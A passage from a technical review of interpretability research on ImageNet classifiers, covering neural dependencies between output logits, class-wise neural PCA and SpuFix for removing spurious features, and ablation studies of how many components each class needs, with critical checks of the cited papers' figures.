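| jellyfish, ResNet-18 | same network | torpedo 0.498, nautilus 0.428, spot 0.349 |
| great egret, ResNet-50 | same network | ostrich 0.573, blue heron 0.363, spoonbill 0.314 |
| basketball, Swin-T | same network | volleyball 0.559, unicycle 0.470, ballplayer 0.235 |
| komondor, ViT-S | same network | Tibetan terrier 0.408, swab 0.308, otterhound 0.307 |
| bustard, Swin-T | ResNet-50 | ostrich 0.310, bittern 0.117, crane 0.112 |
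| hamster, ResNet-50 | Swin-T | broccoli 3.395, corn 0.442, guinea pig 0.154 |

The paper presents several of these links as peculiar and as a sign that networks understand images differently from people. Some are less strange than the labels suggest. "Swab" is ImageNet's name for a mop, and a komondor is a dog whose long corded coat looks like one. "Torpedo" is an electric ray, and "spot" is a spotlight, which may resemble a jellyfish glowing in dark water.

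The researchers chose these cases partly because they are odd. Their appendix has more examples for each network and for pairs of networks, and a diagram shows ten ResNet-50 classes that depend on a set of 88 others. The paper gives no summary over all 1,000 classes, so these examples don't show how well the method works for a typical class.

For predictions between networks, the candidates exclude the source network's own neuron for the target class. For example, the ResNet-50 hamster logit must be predicted from Swin-T's other 999 neurons. Both networks learned the same labels from the same image collection, so their hamster neurons probably respond similarly. If so, Swin-T neurons that predict Swin-T's hamster neuron would also predict ResNet-50's. The results suggest that dependencies come more from the images and labels than from chance effects in a single training run.

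The paper also writes the hamster example as an equation, but with different weights:

ResNet-50 hamster ≈ 3.395 × broccoli + 3.395 × guinea pig + 3.395 × corn

The equation and the table give different weights. Suppose that for some picture the Swin-T logits on the right side of the equation are 1 for broccoli, 4 for guinea pig and 1 for corn. The equation predicts a hamster logit of 20.4, while the table's weights predict 4.5. The equation probably contains a copying error, because it gives all three classes the same weight, which a lasso fit rarely does. If the table is right, broccoli has 22 times the weight of guinea pig. This may be because photographs of pet rodents often include vegetables, but the paper does not test this explanation.

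### Size of the errors

The researchers replaced each target logit with its prediction, left the other 999 logits unchanged, and compared the network's answers before and after.

| Target network | Absolute error | Relative error | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.57 | 18.7% | 61.0% → 60.9% | 84% → 72% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 6.8% | 64.9% → 64.9% | 92% → 92% |
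| Swin-T | 0.93 | 10.4% | 40.1% → 40.1% | 92% → 94% |
| ViT-S | 4.28 | 29.7% | 45.9% → 45.9% | 100% → 96% |
| Swin-T, from ResNet-50 | 1.78 | 20.7% | 69.5% → 69.5% | 96% → 94% |
| ResNet-50, from Swin-T | 3.94 | 21.1% | 49.2% → 49.0% | 100% → 94% |

These errors are much larger than the definition allows, which requires ε to be far below 1. An error of 0.93 in one logit changes the ratio of that class's probability to any other's by a factor of about 2.5, and an error of 4.28 changes it by a factor of about 72. The examples are therefore rough predictions, though they often preserve the classifier's answer.

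The preprint of *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* reverses the labels of the two error columns, so the relative errors appear to be between 0.9% and 4.3% and the fit looks better.

The paper's proof also understates how accurate the fit must be. To guarantee an error below 0.5 for at least 99% of images, the standard inequality requires a mean squared error of at most ε²δ, which is 0.0025. The paper uses εδ, which allows 0.005.

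### Effect on the answers

Accuracy over all images barely changed, but this is a weak test of how well one logit was predicted. With 50 validation images per class, a network that never output "jellyfish" would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so even a useless prediction that was always very low would pass.

The accuracies in the table are also puzzling, because a pretrained network has only one accuracy on the validation set. ResNet-50 starts at 64.9% in one row and 49.2% in another, and Swin-T at 40.1% and 69.5%. In a later experiment, the same two designs reach 76.37% and 82.16%, respectively. According to the appendix, the researchers used official models and the whole validation set, but it does not explain the low values. Since the starting value changes with the target class, the measure must depend on the class in a way the paper does not define.

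The paper's figure and table also don't match for Swin-T and ViT-S. The figure gives 45.8% for basketball and 62.3% for komondor, so the errors in the table may be for different classes.

Accuracy on the class's own images is more informative. The ResNet-18 prediction lost a net six of 42 correct answers, and no other case changed by more than three. These changes are smaller than the fitting method would suggest. If all classes are equally common, a class's own images make up 0.1% of the average that the lasso minimises, so underestimating the logit by 10 on every one of them would add only 0.1 to the mean squared error.

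Accuracy could be high on these images but fall on other classes. The egret weights, including 0.026 for white stork, add up to 1.28. If all four birds have a logit of 10, the predicted egret logit is 12.8, which is higher than all four. This helps the classifier recognize egrets, but it could also make it label other birds as egrets. Anyone repeating the experiment should count how many pictures from other classes get a different label.

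### Averages and shared shifts

Without centring, two unrelated logits can seem to predict each other. Suppose two neurons have independent logits, each with mean 10 and variance 1. The best weight for predicting one from the other is 0.99, and the typical error is about 14% of the logit's size, which is within the range in the table. But the mean squared error is 1.99, compared with 1 for always guessing 10. How much this affects the published results depends on the mean logits, which the paper does not report.

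Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it can also break a dependency. Adding 10 raises the true jellyfish logit by 10 but the predicted one by 15.5, because the four jellyfish weights add up to 1.55. A dependency can therefore hold for one network and fail for another that gives the same probabilities.

It is also unclear whether the fit included a constant. The appendix says the researchers left all settings at their defaults except the penalty and the number of iterations. According to its documentation, *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso* fits a constant by default. If the researchers did not switch this off, their method differed from their definition, and the published weights alone would not reproduce the predictions.

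A better test would subtract each image's mean logit, fit a constant term, and report the share of variance explained on new images. It would also make the same predictions from an equal number of randomly chosen classes, to show whether the choice of classes matters.

### Adding new classes

If old logits can predict new ones, a network might learn new classes without changing its existing weights. The researchers trained networks on 900, 950 or 999 ImageNet classes, froze them, and then learned weights that turned the old logits into logits for the remaining classes. The comparison networks trained on all 1,000 classes from the start. Both sets of networks used 500 images per class, which may explain why they were less accurate than the official models.

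| New classes | ResNet-50, all classes together | ResNet-50, new classes added | Swin-T, all classes together | Swin-T, new classes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.47% | 68.03% | 71.49% | 71.49% |
| 50 | 68.47% | 68.45% | 71.49% | 71.58% |
| 1 | 68.47% | 68.46% | 71.49% | 71.56% |

The row for 100 classes is the most useful because a network that never recognised any of them would lose roughly seven points, while one that failed on a single new class would lose at most 0.1. The researchers also tested the single new class on 500 pairs of images, each with one picture of the class and one of something else. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.5% for ResNet-50 and from 76.2% to 78.0% for Swin-T. Learning the new weights took less than 60% of the usual time per epoch.

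However, each of the 100 new classes in this experiment could use all 900 old logits as predictors. Swin-T has only 768 penultimate features, so 900 logits normally preserve all the information in them. The method therefore amounts to training a new output layer on frozen features. The result shows that features learned for 900 classes also suit 100 similar ones, which could be true even if no class's logit could be predicted from a few others.

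When the networks had to choose only among the 100 new classes, adding those classes later gave better results than joint training (71.06% against 68.87% for ResNet-50 and 72.47% against 70.73% for Swin-T). The preprint reports a much larger gap for ResNet-50, 48.90% against 36.94%.

The final ResNet-50 figures are hard to reconcile with the network's overall accuracy. The jointly trained network reaches 67.43% when choosing among only the 900 old classes, and its weighted average over the old and new classes is 67.6%, below the 68.47% it reaches when choosing among all classes. Ruling out answers from the wrong group cannot make a network less accurate, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or images.

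### Suppressing a dependency

The researchers also asked whether removing an odd dependency makes a network more robust. For each network, they chose one pair of classes by hand and added the absolute value of the pair's average product, |E[zᵢzⱼ]|, to the training loss with a weight of 0.2. They tested the resulting networks on ImageNet and on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The ImageNet-O score measures how well low confidence identifies these pictures, and higher is better.

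| Network | Dependency weight | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-O score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.70 → 0.02 | 69.83% → 70.12% | 15.15 → 15.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.10 → 0.0005 | 76.37% → 76.66% | 13.98 → 14.07 |
| ViT-S | 0.10 → 0.003 | 80.67% → 81.52% | 28.54 → 31.14 |
| Swin-T | 0.39 → 0.01 | 82.16% → 82.18% | 27.66 → 28.13 |

The added term almost eliminated the chosen dependency in all four networks. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. ViT-S classified about 425 more validation images correctly, but the two classes in the pair have only 100 images between them, so most of the gain must come from images of other classes.

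A difference in training could explain this improvement. The comparison networks trained normally for 90 epochs, while the others trained normally for 60 and were then fine-tuned for 30 with the extra term. Repeating the fine-tuning without the term would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the dependency.

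## Decomposing the activity of a single output neuron

Predicting the macaw logit from the ostrich and bittern logits shows that the macaw neuron is partly redundant, but not which parts of a picture raise its activity. Class-wise neural PCA can help identify those parts by decomposing the weighted penultimate features that add up to the logit. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues used it in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) to find classes that a network recognises partly by something other than the object itself, such as hummingbirds by the feeders they drink from.

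### Writing a logit as a sum of contributions

The method takes one class at a time and uses the training images of that class:

1. For each image, multiply every penultimate feature by its weight for the class, which gives one term per feature.
2. Subtract each term's average over the class.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred terms and find its eigenvectors. There are as many of these components as there are features.
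4. Calculate each component's contribution to an image's logit, which is the component's strength in the image multiplied by the sum of the eigenvector's entries.

With b for the neuron's constant, ψ̄ⱼ for the average of term j and αₗ for the contribution of component l, the logit is

z = b + Σⱼ ψ̄ⱼ + Σₗ αₗ

The first two parts are the same for every image. The equation is exact, even for images of other classes, because the full set of eigenvectors covers every direction in which the terms can vary. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, but reversing it flips the signs of both the strength and the sum of the entries, so the contribution stays the same. A positive contribution always means the component raises the logit above its class average.

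Suppose a hummingbird neuron has two features with weights of 2 and 1, a constant of −1, and four training images:

| Image | Features | Weighted terms | Terms minus their averages | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5, 1 | 7, 1 | 3, −3 | 7 |
| B | 0.5, 7 | 1, 7 | −3, 3 | 7 |
| C | 2.5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 9 |
| D | 1.5, 3 | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 5 |

Both terms have a mean of 4 and a variance of 5, and their covariance is −4. The eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 9, and (1, 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 1. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but its entries sum to zero, so it contributes nothing to the logit of any image. It separates images A and B, which reach the same logit through different features. The entries of the second component sum to √2, and its strength in image C is also √2, so it contributes 2. The logit of C is −1 + 8 + 0 + 2 = 9.

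Each component contributes its eigenvalue times the square of the sum of its entries to the variance of the logit within the class. In the example, these contributions add up to 9 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, the variance of the four logits. With 2,048 features, the squared sum averages 1 over all components but can be as high as 2,048. The components with the most variance therefore do not necessarily change the logit most.

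A contribution also describes only one logit, while the classifier's answer depends on how that logit compares with the others. A bird feeder might raise the logits of several bird classes at once, so Neuhaus and colleagues also looked at the network's probabilities and answers.

### Searching ImageNet for spurious components

Bird feeders often appear in pictures of hummingbirds, but a feeder can be present without a bird. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature spurious if the classifier treats it as evidence for the class, and harmful if the feature alone is enough to make the classifier predict that class. They note that people also use context to become more confident, so a spurious feature is not always harmful.

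The study used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images with small pixel changes designed to cause misclassification. This made the network more robust to such changes but less accurate on ordinary images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 81.2% for a standard ResNet-50 in the same study.

Visualising the components required the robust network. For each component, a program started with a plain grey picture and adjusted the pixels over 200 steps to maximise the component's contribution. The limit on the total change was equivalent to about 8% of the brightness range per pixel value in a 224 × 224 picture. This procedure produces recognisable objects in the robust network but meaningless noise in a standard one. The picture for the second hummingbird component shows a feeder without a bird, and the network assigns this picture a hummingbird probability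 of about 100%.

Each class has 2,048 components, too many for people to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the eigenvalues and contributions decayed quickly, but give no figures. They made pictures for the 128 components with the most variance, then kept the ten whose pictures received the highest probability for the class. These cutoffs don't estimate how many components a class needs, which would have to be tested by ablation. Selecting by variance could also exclude a component that strongly affects the logit. For example, a component with an eigenvalue of just 0.01 would add about 20 to the variance of the logit if its 2,048 entries were all equal.

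A machine-learning researcher then inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes. The screen showed the artificial picture, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heat maps of the image regions that raised the contribution. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The artificial picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
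- All five training images contained that thing.
- The heat maps lay mostly outside the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and rejected 15. The remaining 322 components came from 233 classes, or 230 according to the 2023 conference version by Neuhaus and colleagues.

The second check removed doubtful cases but could not recover components that the first person had missed. Working at 4.5 seconds per component, that person may have missed many. The total of 322 also depends on the robust network and the strict criteria, so it is a poor estimate of how many spurious features ImageNet classifiers use.

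Class-wise neural PCA is good at finding subgroups within a class, but it can miss a spurious feature that nearly always accompanies the class. In the hummingbird class, the third component captures feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. Suppose a feeder adds 6 to the logit in 15% of images and nothing in the rest. Its average effect is 0.9, but its variance is about 4.6. If every hummingbird image contained an identical feeder, the same 6 would become part of the constant, and no component would contain it.

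### Pictures with a feeder but no bird

To test whether a component could trigger a class prediction in real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million OpenImages pictures by the component's contribution. For each of several classes, they checked the top 625 pictures that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture if it did not show the class object and three standard networks (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) also assigned it to the class. This left between 77 pictures (for hummingbird) and 179 (for freight car, whose spurious feature was graffiti).

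Many of the hummingbird pictures showed red flowers instead of feeders. The artificial picture for this component also has features of red flowers. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate these flowers. The label "bird feeder" therefore describes only part of what the component responds to. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers added some from Flickr.

They published ten pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. The component contributes between 2.9 and 5.9 to the pictures' hummingbird logits, compared with −1.0 to 2.2 for five random training images of hummingbirds. The reported probabilities of "hummingbird" range from 78% to 94%. Two of the pictures show bees on the feeder, and all four networks classified both as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

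These examples show that the feature can trigger the answer in several networks, which suggests that the training images are largely responsible. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers selected pictures that all four networks got wrong.

Such mistakes can have little effect on test accuracy, since ImageNet has no class for feeders without birds. But a spurious feature that two classes share can cause errors on the validation set. For example, water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks classify many fountains as fireboats.

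### The Spurious ImageNet dataset

For a larger test, the researchers chose 100 spurious components from different classes and collected 75 pictures for each, making a dataset of 7,500 pictures called Spurious ImageNet. They included a picture only if two people agreed that it contained the spurious feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four networks misclassified it.

The test compares these pictures with validation images that contain the class object. Its score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random validation image of the class gets a higher probability for the class than a random spurious picture does. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. For bookshop it scored 0.332, so pictures of other storefronts usually received a higher bookshop probability than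 images of real bookshops did.

Networks trained only on ImageNet-1k scored up to 0.882. Training on the larger ImageNet-21k usually helped, probably because it has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A ViT-B transformer scored 0.850 when trained on ImageNet-1k and 0.931 when trained on ImageNet-21k. Fine-tuning the ImageNet-21k version on the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes reduced its score to 0.917.

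Neuhaus and colleagues' table shows that fine-tuning raised the scores of the Swin transformers, from 0.808 to 0.877 for Swin-B and from 0.820 to 0.898 for Swin-L. This contradicts their statement that fine-tuning lowered these scores too.

Networks should be compared with caution, because a picture was included only if at least two of the four networks used for selection misclassified it. This probably lowers the scores of those four and of similar networks. A network can also score high and still misclassify many pictures, since the score depends only on how the probabilities rank. A ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k training scored 0.93 for quill, where the spurious feature is handwriting, yet it classified 71% of the pictures without a quill as "quill". (A figure caption in the same paper gives 76%.) For ice-hockey puck, one score was 0.69, and all the pictures without a puck were classified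 as "puck". The puck is so small in the training images, or so often invisible, that the researchers believe the network never learned to recognise it.

### Cutting off a component's contribution

Because the logit is a sum of contributions, an analyst can remove one without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues call their method SpuFix. For each class, it subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people marked as spurious:

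z(new) = z − Σₗ max(αₗ, 0)

The sum runs over the spurious components only. Negative contributions stay in place because they may represent a different visual feature.

One of the feeder pictures had a hummingbird probability of 94% and a contribution of 5.7. Subtracting 5.7 from the logit divides the odds of "hummingbird" by about 300, which lowers the probability to about 5% if nothing else changes. In a picture of a hummingbird at a feeder, the contributions from the bird itself remain after the subtraction.

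SpuFix does not completely remove the feature's influence, because contributions measure the difference from the class average. A contribution of zero therefore means an average amount of feeder. In the earlier example, where feeders added 6 to the logit in 15% of images, the average effect of 0.9 would remain in the constant and therefore in every image's logit.

Neuhaus and colleagues applied SpuFix to another network without repeating the PCA or the labelling. They ran the hummingbird training images through both networks and found the direction in the second network's weighted features whose strength had the largest covariance with the feeder contribution in the robust network. This direction is the sum, over all the images, of the second network's centred weighted features multiplied by that image's feeder contribution, with the sum scaled to length 1.

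If a class has several spurious components, the matching directions in the second network may not be orthogonal. Suppose they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an image differs from the class average by (1, 0). Measuring each strength separately would give 1 and 0.6, although the first direction alone accounts for the difference. SpuFix instead finds the combination of directions that best fits the difference, which here gives strengths of 1 and 0.

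The next table shows the results for some of the networks tested.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% → 81.2% | 0.851 → 0.860 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 (512-pixel images) | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k training | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 → 0.913 |
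| BEiT-L, ImageNet-21k training | 88.6% → 88.6% | 0.921 → 0.927 |

In the robust ResNet-50, the score rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. Bookshop improved from 0.332 to 0.932 and flagpole from 0.279 to 0.819. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 300 validation images. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that the model had classified some of these images correctly for the wrong reason, since objects such as pucks and balance beams are often outside the cropped image. They do not say how many of the 300 images this explains.

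The gains in other networks were usually much smaller. Some of these networks already relied less on the spurious features, and the matching step can only approximate the original component. An EfficientNet-B5 trained with extra images stayed at 0.924. Two ResNet-50s trained on other large image collections lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which was among the larger losses.

The robust network's result may be too favourable, because the same contributions that SpuFix removes were also used to choose the dataset's pictures. To check this, the researchers collected ten new pictures each for hummingbird, gondola and flagpole without using a network to select them.

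| Class | Spurious feature | Wrong answers out of 10 | Average class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hummingbird | bird feeder | 6 → 3 | 0.57 → 0.13 |
| gondola | buildings and canal | 8 → 4 | 0.61 → 0.13 |
| flagpole | US flag | 7 → 0 | 0.70 → 0.05 |

This is good evidence that SpuFix works outside the dataset, although it covers only 30 pictures and three classes. Cutting off randomly chosen components with equally large contributions would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right components and how much comes from lowering the class's logit in general.

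### Ranking single neurons instead

In an earlier study that produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, Singla and Feizi looked for spurious features in individual neurons of the penultimate layer. For each class, they averaged every neuron's weighted activity over the training images that the network assigned to that class. People then inspected the five neurons with the highest averages.

Averaging and PCA tend to miss different features, because a high average identifies features that are important for the class as a whole, while PCA identifies features that differ between its images. In the earlier example, a neuron that added 2 to every hummingbird logit would rank above the feeder, which added 0.9 on average. But the neuron would not appear in any principal component, because its contribution would not vary.

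Singla and Feizi reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many as the 322 from class-wise neural PCA. The totals are not comparable because the studies used different networks and different standards. Singla and Feizi relied mainly on heat maps and required only a majority of five people to agree.

For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed components for Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50. For every class, they took the top five components and the top five neurons, and compared the five training images with the highest values for each. The components' images were more varied by three measures of visual similarity, and fewer images were repeated across components than across neurons. The most repeats in any class was 28 for neurons and 10 for components. In the badger class, three neurons had the same five images.

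With greater variety, people spend less time looking at the same feature twice. For the hummingbird class, the components revealed the feeder, but the five neurons had similar images and did not. Perpendicular components can still look similar, though. For example, two of the lumbermill components showed tree trunks.

The comparison also shows that human labels can be unreliable. Four of the top neurons for the class "groom" had nearly the same images, yet people labelled three of them spurious and one a genuine feature of the class. Requiring everyone to agree makes false alarms less likely but makes spurious features easier to miss.

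### Visualisation with diffusion models

Pictures that start from plain grey can be hard to interpret, and making them requires a robust network. In an appendix, Neuhaus and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures by gradually removing noise, to add only the spurious feature to existing photographs. Adding graffiti, for example, changed the robust network's prediction to "freight car".

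That version still needed the robust network to guide the changes. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) removed this requirement by using the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method repeatedly adjusts the generator's starting noise and text guidance to raise or lower a chosen value in the classifier, such as a component's contribution. A penalty discourages changes to the main object, so most changes occur in the background.

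The researchers applied this to components that Neuhaus and colleagues had already marked as spurious. Starting with pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they maximised the first component of the great white shark class. The water surface changed and the classifier's prediction became "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no shark appeared. They also raised and lowered components for flowers in pictures of cabbage butterflies and for branches in pictures of indris, a type of lemur. The classifier's confidence changed considerably while the animals stayed almost the same.

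This is a more direct test than searching a photo collection, because the two versions of a picture share most of their content. However, the results for components are selected examples, without a success rate for all 322 components. The program might also make small changes elsewhere in the picture that affect the classifier. Augustin and colleagues add that the method can fail if Stable Diffusion cannot generate the relevant feature.

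They measured where the effect appeared for eight single neurons from Singla and Feizi's study. In the generated pictures, the four spurious neurons had 77–86% of their heat-map activity outside the main object, compared with 31–50% for the four genuine ones. The penalty on changing the object pushes activity into the background in both groups, so the difference between them is more informative than the percentages themselves.

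### Work from 2025 and 2026

Two newer methods, both tested on Salient ImageNet, describe single penultimate neurons in words. *DEXTER* (2025) uses text to guide a diffusion model towards pictures that activate a neuron. Its test used 30 classes, 15 in which people had labelled all five top neurons spurious and 15 in which they had labelled all five genuine. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve its description of a neuron step by step. For neuron 1067 of a robust ResNet-50, DEXTER gave the label "tractor" and LINE gave "golfcart". Automatic descriptions can save labelling time, but this disagreement shows that they need checking.

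*SpurLens* (2025) reused the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet to test language models that accept images. GPT-4 suggested 32 possible spurious features for each class, and the study measured which affected the models most. For great white shark, where the PCA component represents water and foam, the strongest feature was a boat, the ocean or fish, depending on the model. Different types of model can therefore rely on spurious features for the same class without relying on exactly the same ones.

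Other studies examine how to correct and detect spurious features. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) finds which of a network's weights to edit by training part of a copy of the network to recognise the spurious feature as if it were a class. This requires labelled images of the feature, whereas SpuFix requires people to label the components once. *Corner Cases* (2025) cautions that less is known about how well such corrections work when the size or position of the main object changes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) looks for spurious features in another type of network and analyses misclassified ImageNet images separately.

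## How many components each class needs, tested by removing them

SpuFix removes components that people have marked as spurious. An analyst can similarly count the components a class needs by removing more and more of them until the network stops recognising the class. No published study appears to do this for every class of an unmodified ImageNet classifier. The closest experiments remove channels from hidden layers, limit how many features each output neuron can use, or keep random subsets of neurons.

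### Why variance is a poor guide

The classifier's answer depends on the differences between logits. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of two output neurons, and let v be a component of the penultimate features with variance λ. The component adds this amount to the variance of the difference between the two logits:

λ ((w₁ − w₂) · v)²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose this sum is 0.01 for a component with a variance of 100, and 2 for a component with a variance of 1. The first component then adds 0.01 and the second adds 4. PCA ranks the first far above the second, but the second has 400 times as much effect on the choice between the two classes.

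The earlier network with two groups of 500 classes is an extreme case. Deleting its dominant logit component changes none of its predictions. Keeping only that component gives all 500 classes in a group the same logit, so the choice among them is random and accuracy is about 0.2%.

### Keeping and deleting components

A direct test uses the original output layer and changes only its input:

1. Compute the principal components of the penultimate features over training images of all classes.
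2. For each validation image, keep the strengths of the first m components and set the others to zero. Because the features are centred, this puts the other components at their average.
3. Add the average features back and pass the result through the original output layer.
4. Record the accuracy on the images of one class, the accuracy on all other images, and the number of other images that the network assigns to that class.
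5. Repeat this for larger and larger m. Then repeat the whole test, deleting the first m components instead of keeping them.

Plotting both accuracies against m shows where the class starts to depend on further components. One possible count of the components the class needs is the smallest m that preserves 90% of its original accuracy.

Keeping only some components tests whether they are sufficient to recognise a class, which is different from deleting them to test whether they are necessary. Suppose a network can recognise huskies either by their shape or by the snow around them, with a separate component for each. The first test gives a count of one, because either component is enough on its own. The second gives a count of two, because the network fails only when both are deleted.

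The accuracy on other classes matters because a class can appear to need no components. If the analyst centres the features on the husky average and keeps no components, every image gets the features of an average husky. The network then classifies every image as a husky, so it is 100% accurate on huskies and wrong on all other classes. Class-wise neural PCA has a similar problem, because with no components the husky logit stays at its class average even for a picture of a bus.

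Three controls help interpret the curves. Using the m components with the least variance shows whether PCA's order matters. Using m random neurons shows whether components are better than single neurons. The third control uses m random directions, but ten random directions in a layer of 2,048 features carry only about 0.5% of the variance on average. Deleting them will probably do little harm, so the analyst should also try random directions that carry as much variance as the components.

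Feng and colleagues tested all classes together and found that keeping only 131 components preserved 95% of ResNet-50's accuracy. This average could hide large differences between classes. If all classes start out equally accurate, a 5% loss could mean that each class loses 5% of its correct answers, or that 50 of the 1,000 classes fail completely.

For a class with 50 validation images and 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is almost 6 percentage points. Comparing answers to the same images before and after removing components reduces this uncertainty, but small differences between classes could still be due to chance.

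### Why retraining changes the count

Many studies train a new classifier on the components they keep. This measures how much information the components contain, which may be more than the original output layer can use.

Suppose a network's features have collapsed for the classes dog, wolf and car, and the analyst keeps only one component, with entries proportional to 3, 1 and −4. The next table shows the remaining logits, up to a common scale.

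| Image | Strength | dog | wolf | car | Original network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 9 | 3 | −12 | dog |
| wolf | 1 | 3 | 1 | −4 | dog |
| car | −4 | −12 | −4 | 16 | car |

The original network now classifies every wolf as a dog. A new classifier could learn that a strength of 1 means wolf and get all three classes right. One component is therefore enough for a retrained classifier, but not for the original network.

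### Contribution decomposition

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about single classes, from experiments that removed groups of hidden channels from a ResNet-50. A channel is a set of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions in the image. The paper's method, CODEC, groups channels by how much they contribute to the output rather than by how active they are.

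A simple way to calculate a neuron's contribution is to multiply its activity by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with that activity. For a penultimate feature, the gradient is its weight, so the products are the terms that class-wise neural PCA analyses. In earlier layers, the gradient can be misleading. If the logit rises by 1 as a neuron's activity goes from 0 to 1 and then stays constant, a neuron with an activity of 3 has a gradient of zero, although it raised the logit by 1.

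Integrated gradients avoid this problem. The method moves in small steps from a baseline image to the real one, multiplies the change in the neuron's activity at each step by the gradient there, and adds up the results. Melander and colleagues used ten steps, which gives the neuron in the example a contribution of 0.9, close to the true value of 1. With enough steps, the contributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference in the logit between the two images.

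The researchers calculated contributions to the highest logit for all 50,000 validation images and summed them over the positions in each channel. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions, with three times as many modes as channels. Each mode is a list of channels with non-negative weights. The modes explained 85% of the variance in the contributions, averaged over the layers.

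The researchers linked modes to classes by correlating the strength of each mode with a variable that is 1 for images of a class and 0 for all others. They counted a mode as related to a class if the correlation was above 0.2. They report the number of related modes only in plots, which show that classes were on average well covered in the later layers.

The number of related modes does not show how many components a class needs. A correlation of 0.2 is a lenient criterion for a class with 50 images out of 50,000. For example, a mode that is equally strong in every image of 24 classes, and absent from all other images, has a correlation of about 0.2 with each of the 24 classes. The number of related modes also rose with the size of the autoencoder, and Melander and colleagues suggest that the extra modes were redundant.

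### Removing black widows and dogs

In an ablation experiment on the class "black widow", Melander and colleagues took the two modes that correlated most with the class and removed the 2% of channels with the highest weights in those modes (about 20 channels in a layer of 1,024). Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

They also ran the test on randomly chosen classes, varying the percentage of channels removed. Eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when the modes were based on contributions than when they were based on activity. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks, which suggests that groups of channels become more specific to classes around that depth.

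The experiment used modes based on activity and a random class other than the target as comparisons. It did not test removing an equal number of random channels, which would have shown how much damage any removal of this size causes. The random class is also rarely closely related to the target. ImageNet has five other spider classes, so the chance of comparing black widow with another spider is about 0.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the 2% of channels are specific to black widows or used for spiders in general.

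Melander and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the selected channels. The network could then classify only the target class accurately. But a network that labeled every image "black widow" would also score 100% on black widows and zero on everything else. Ruling this out would require counting how many other images the network labels "black widow".

For dogs, the researchers added up all modes whose correlation with the 120 breeds as a group was above 0.2. Removing the channels in this combined pattern from the last few blocks left the network unable to classify dogs but largely unaffected on other classes. Keeping only these channels preserved dog classification and reduced accuracy on other classes to nearly zero.

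Here the same threshold selects much broader modes. Even a mode that responds only to dogs must respond to about six breeds before its correlation with the whole group reaches 0.2. The combined pattern therefore probably consists of features that many breeds share, which fits the idea that related classes depend on common components. It doesn't show how many components a single breed needs.

The method worked less well on the vision transformer ViT-B. Removing an entire attention layer or MLP block lowered performance by only about 10%, because skip connections carry information past it. If information can bypass a layer, removing that layer underestimates how much a class needs the information.

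### Output layers with few features

A different approach limits how many penultimate features each output neuron can use. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and trained a new output layer on them with the elastic net, which combines the lasso penalty with a penalty on squared weights. They trained a series of these layers with different penalty strengths and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out training images was within 5% of the best.

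*Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) used the same procedure to reduce the average number of features per class to at most five, then continued training the rest of the network so that its features could adapt to the sparse layer. In some experiments, all 1,000 classes also had to share 50 features.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Features per class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
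| Wong and colleagues | nothing | 2,048 | 74.0% |
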